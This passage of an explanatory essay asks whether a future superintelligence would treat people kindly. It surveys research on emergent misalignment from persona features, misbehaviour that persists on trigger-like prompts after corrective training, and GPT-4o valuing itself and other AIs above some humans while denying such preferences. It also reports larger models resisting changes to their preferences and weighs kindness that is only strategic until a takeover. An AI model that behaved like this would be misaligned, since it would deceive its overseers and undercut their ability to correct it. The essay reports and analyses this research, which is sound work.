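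Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' internal activity before and after this kind of fine-tuning. They found several patterns corresponding to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that had the most influence over the bad behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* notes that this pattern is active on quotes from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a shared set of such patterns already exists before fine-tuning. Blocking this set during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding it to a model without this fine-tuning caused broad misalignment.

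Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where the patterns come from. They studied four open-weight models, which anyone can download. By strengthening a single pattern, they could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They could also return misbehaving models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

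But fine-tuning models on those stories did not reliably make them misbehave, while fine-tuning them on questions and answers based on the same content did. Models seem to learn the role of the villain from human writing, but they may not take it on without being trained on answers given in that role.

These experiments support both sides of the argument about human data. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with just a few hundred harmless examples, so the helpful character seems easy to bring back. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after later harmless training, the bad behaviour no longer showed up in general tests but remained for prompts that resembled the original fine-tuning. Developers could therefore wrongly believe they had restored the helpful character.

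### What language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure language models' preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or the model receiving a kayak, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, swapping the order of the options because models without a clear preference often pick the same letter every time. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tended to choose B.

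The researchers assumed that a model attaches a value to each event, with some random variation. If event x has an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², and likewise for y, the chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap between the two values into a probability using the normal distribution. Events with the same average value give a chance of 50%, and the chance approaches 100% as the gap grows compared with the variation. This fitted larger models' choices better than smaller ones'. The largest models rarely went round in circles: they preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the cases tested.

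To compare lives, the researchers fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives and a and b depend on whose lives they are. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and other AIs' wellbeing above some humans'. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

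It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI intended these values, or that many people on the internet would endorse them, so they give some support to Yudkowsky's claim that training produces distorted results. Other findings are more encouraging. Larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, though there were exceptions. Their preferences were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to pretraining on much of the same data. If they are right, human writing does shape what models prefer. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed, which is encouraging only if those preferences are good.

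A superintelligence with the same curve would be worrying. Going from one life to eight billion adds only about ten times as much value as going from one life to ten, so an AI might think that a small reserve of humans was nearly good enough. But the curve summarises answers to short questions, and nobody knows whether it would hold for such large numbers or for real decisions. In a test with open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest measured value only a little over 60% of the time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

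The researchers then changed a model's preferences, which ants could never do to humans. They fine-tuned a small model from Meta to match a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before fine-tuning and 90.6% afterwards.

### How language models judge harm to animals

Models' attitudes to animals may be a useful clue to how a superintelligence would treat people, because animals are weaker than AI's makers, as people would be weaker than a superintelligence. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tests whether models recognise statements that discriminate against animals because of their species, and whether they judge such statements morally wrong. The models recognised these statements 86% of the time on average, but even the model that condemned them most often, out of 17, did so only 53.1% of the time. Across the models, condemnation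 was lowest for the use of animals for meat, at 28%, and highest for their use for fur, at 49%.

The models' judgements look rather human, since many people eat meat and disapprove of fur. An AI might have learned from people that it is acceptable for the strong to harm the weak for a good enough benefit, and might apply that rule to people. But people also write as though humans matter far more than animals, and a model probably learns that too. The rule would threaten people only if the AI came to see them the way people see animals.

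What a model writes about animals may also differ from what it does. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier tests measure only what models write. In one of them, the tester hides an animal welfare issue in an ordinary request and then pushes back three times against the model's answer. A model could defend the animals' welfare in all three rounds and still book a customer a seat at a bullfight, so researchers need to test what models do when they can use tools.

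### What tests of present models can't show

Nobody can test how a model would treat people by giving it real power over humanity. Present models depend on people, so kindness is usually a good strategy for them. That is one of Christiano's reasons for expecting AI to be kind, but it also makes kindness in a test hard to interpret. A model that cared about people would behave the same way in the test as one that had merely learned what earns rewards, but only the model that cared would have a reason to stay kind after a takeover.

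Looking inside the model may not settle whether it values kindness. Even a con artist needs to understand kindness, and one commenter on Christiano's argument suggests that researchers could find a part of an AI that understands it correctly even though the AI does not value it.

The amount of concern needed to save people may also be too small to measure. In most current tests, models give opinions or make choices in which they lose nothing. A test of *w* would have to distinguish an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for people from one that would give up nothing, and it is unclear what would count as a billionth of a chatbot's resources.

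A superintelligence might also differ greatly from the models people test now. Other AIs might design it, or it might learn much more from its own experience than from human writing. Ilya Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that current methods would keep improving for a while and then peter out, and that nobody yet knew how to build the kind of AI he had in mind.

These limits apply mostly to good results. If a model harms people for a trivial gain while developers are still watching, the developers have a strong reason not to make it more powerful.

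### Should AI care about all sentient life?

In the same interview, Sutskever said he wants companies to build AI that cares about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than making AI care about humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. He argued that people empathize with animals because they model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, since that is most efficient. An AI might come to feel for people in the same way.

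The argument assumes that AI will be sentient, but nobody knows whether it will be. It also assumes that an AI would use its own experience to understand how people feel. That experience might be a poor guide if the AI could copy itself and think thousands of times faster than a person. Human empathy for animals also tends to be strongest for those that seem like people.

Dwarkesh Patel, the host, objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them, so concern for sentient life might not keep humans in control. Sutskever accepted that his aim might not be the best one. But the objection bears more on control than on survival. If resources were divided equally among a quadrillion AIs and eight billion people, the people would together get about eight millionths of the total. That is 8,000 times the billionth that Christiano thinks is enough to keep them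 alive. An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible, no matter whose, would be a greater danger, since it could replace people with happier beings who used less energy.

Sutskever has a similar worry. He said that if a powerful enough AI were very single-minded in pursuing even a sensible aim, such as care for sentient life, "we might not like the results". He would like a limit on the power of the most powerful AIs but isn't sure how to impose one.

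He also finds it mysterious how evolution made people care so reliably about something as abstract as their standing in society. The body has sensors for smells but none for being respected. Evolution's success is encouraging because it shows that a process with no intelligence can instil a complicated concern, but developers can't copy a method that nobody understands.

### If ants had trained humans

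Even if developers could make an AI want whatever they chose, they would still have to choose well. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer supposes that ants had made humans serve the ants' interests, and presents seven imagined memoirs by those humans.

In the first, humans build bridges for ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease and don't know what to do when an epidemic kills the ants. In the second, humans have more freedom and greatly enjoy killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the ants, so that they can kill the anteaters there. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

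Other ants are more cautious. In one memoir, humans may only give information, but they can't explain infection to an ant. In another, humans may do only what an ant would recognise, so they can lead a sick ant away from its nest but can't develop a medicine, and many colonies collapse.

In the sixth memoir, the ant hill is sacred, so humans must not change it. They protect the ants on Earth from disease, meteorites and volcanoes, and fill Mars with laboratories to do this. In the last memoir, humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A council studies the evidence and decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would have to be different from real ants.

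Conitzer accepts that the analogy breaks down because AI is "of our own creation", whereas ants did not create humans. He sets aside how ants could have shaped humans and asks only what success would look like. Building the AI doesn't answer that question, because the builders have to give instructions about options they can't imagine. He suggests that many researchers may have a less extreme AI in mind, such as one that is only a little smarter than people or far better than them at only some things.

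People are better placed than his ants, since they understand disease and could ask an AI to explain much of what it planned. Conitzer suspects that some things would still be beyond them, noting that people have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery. But the ants fare much better in some of his memoirs than in others. In the sixth, they stay alive and safe, which is a good result unless they wanted more, such as to see other planets. People who asked an AI only to spare them would have much less to get right than people who asked it to make their lives go well.
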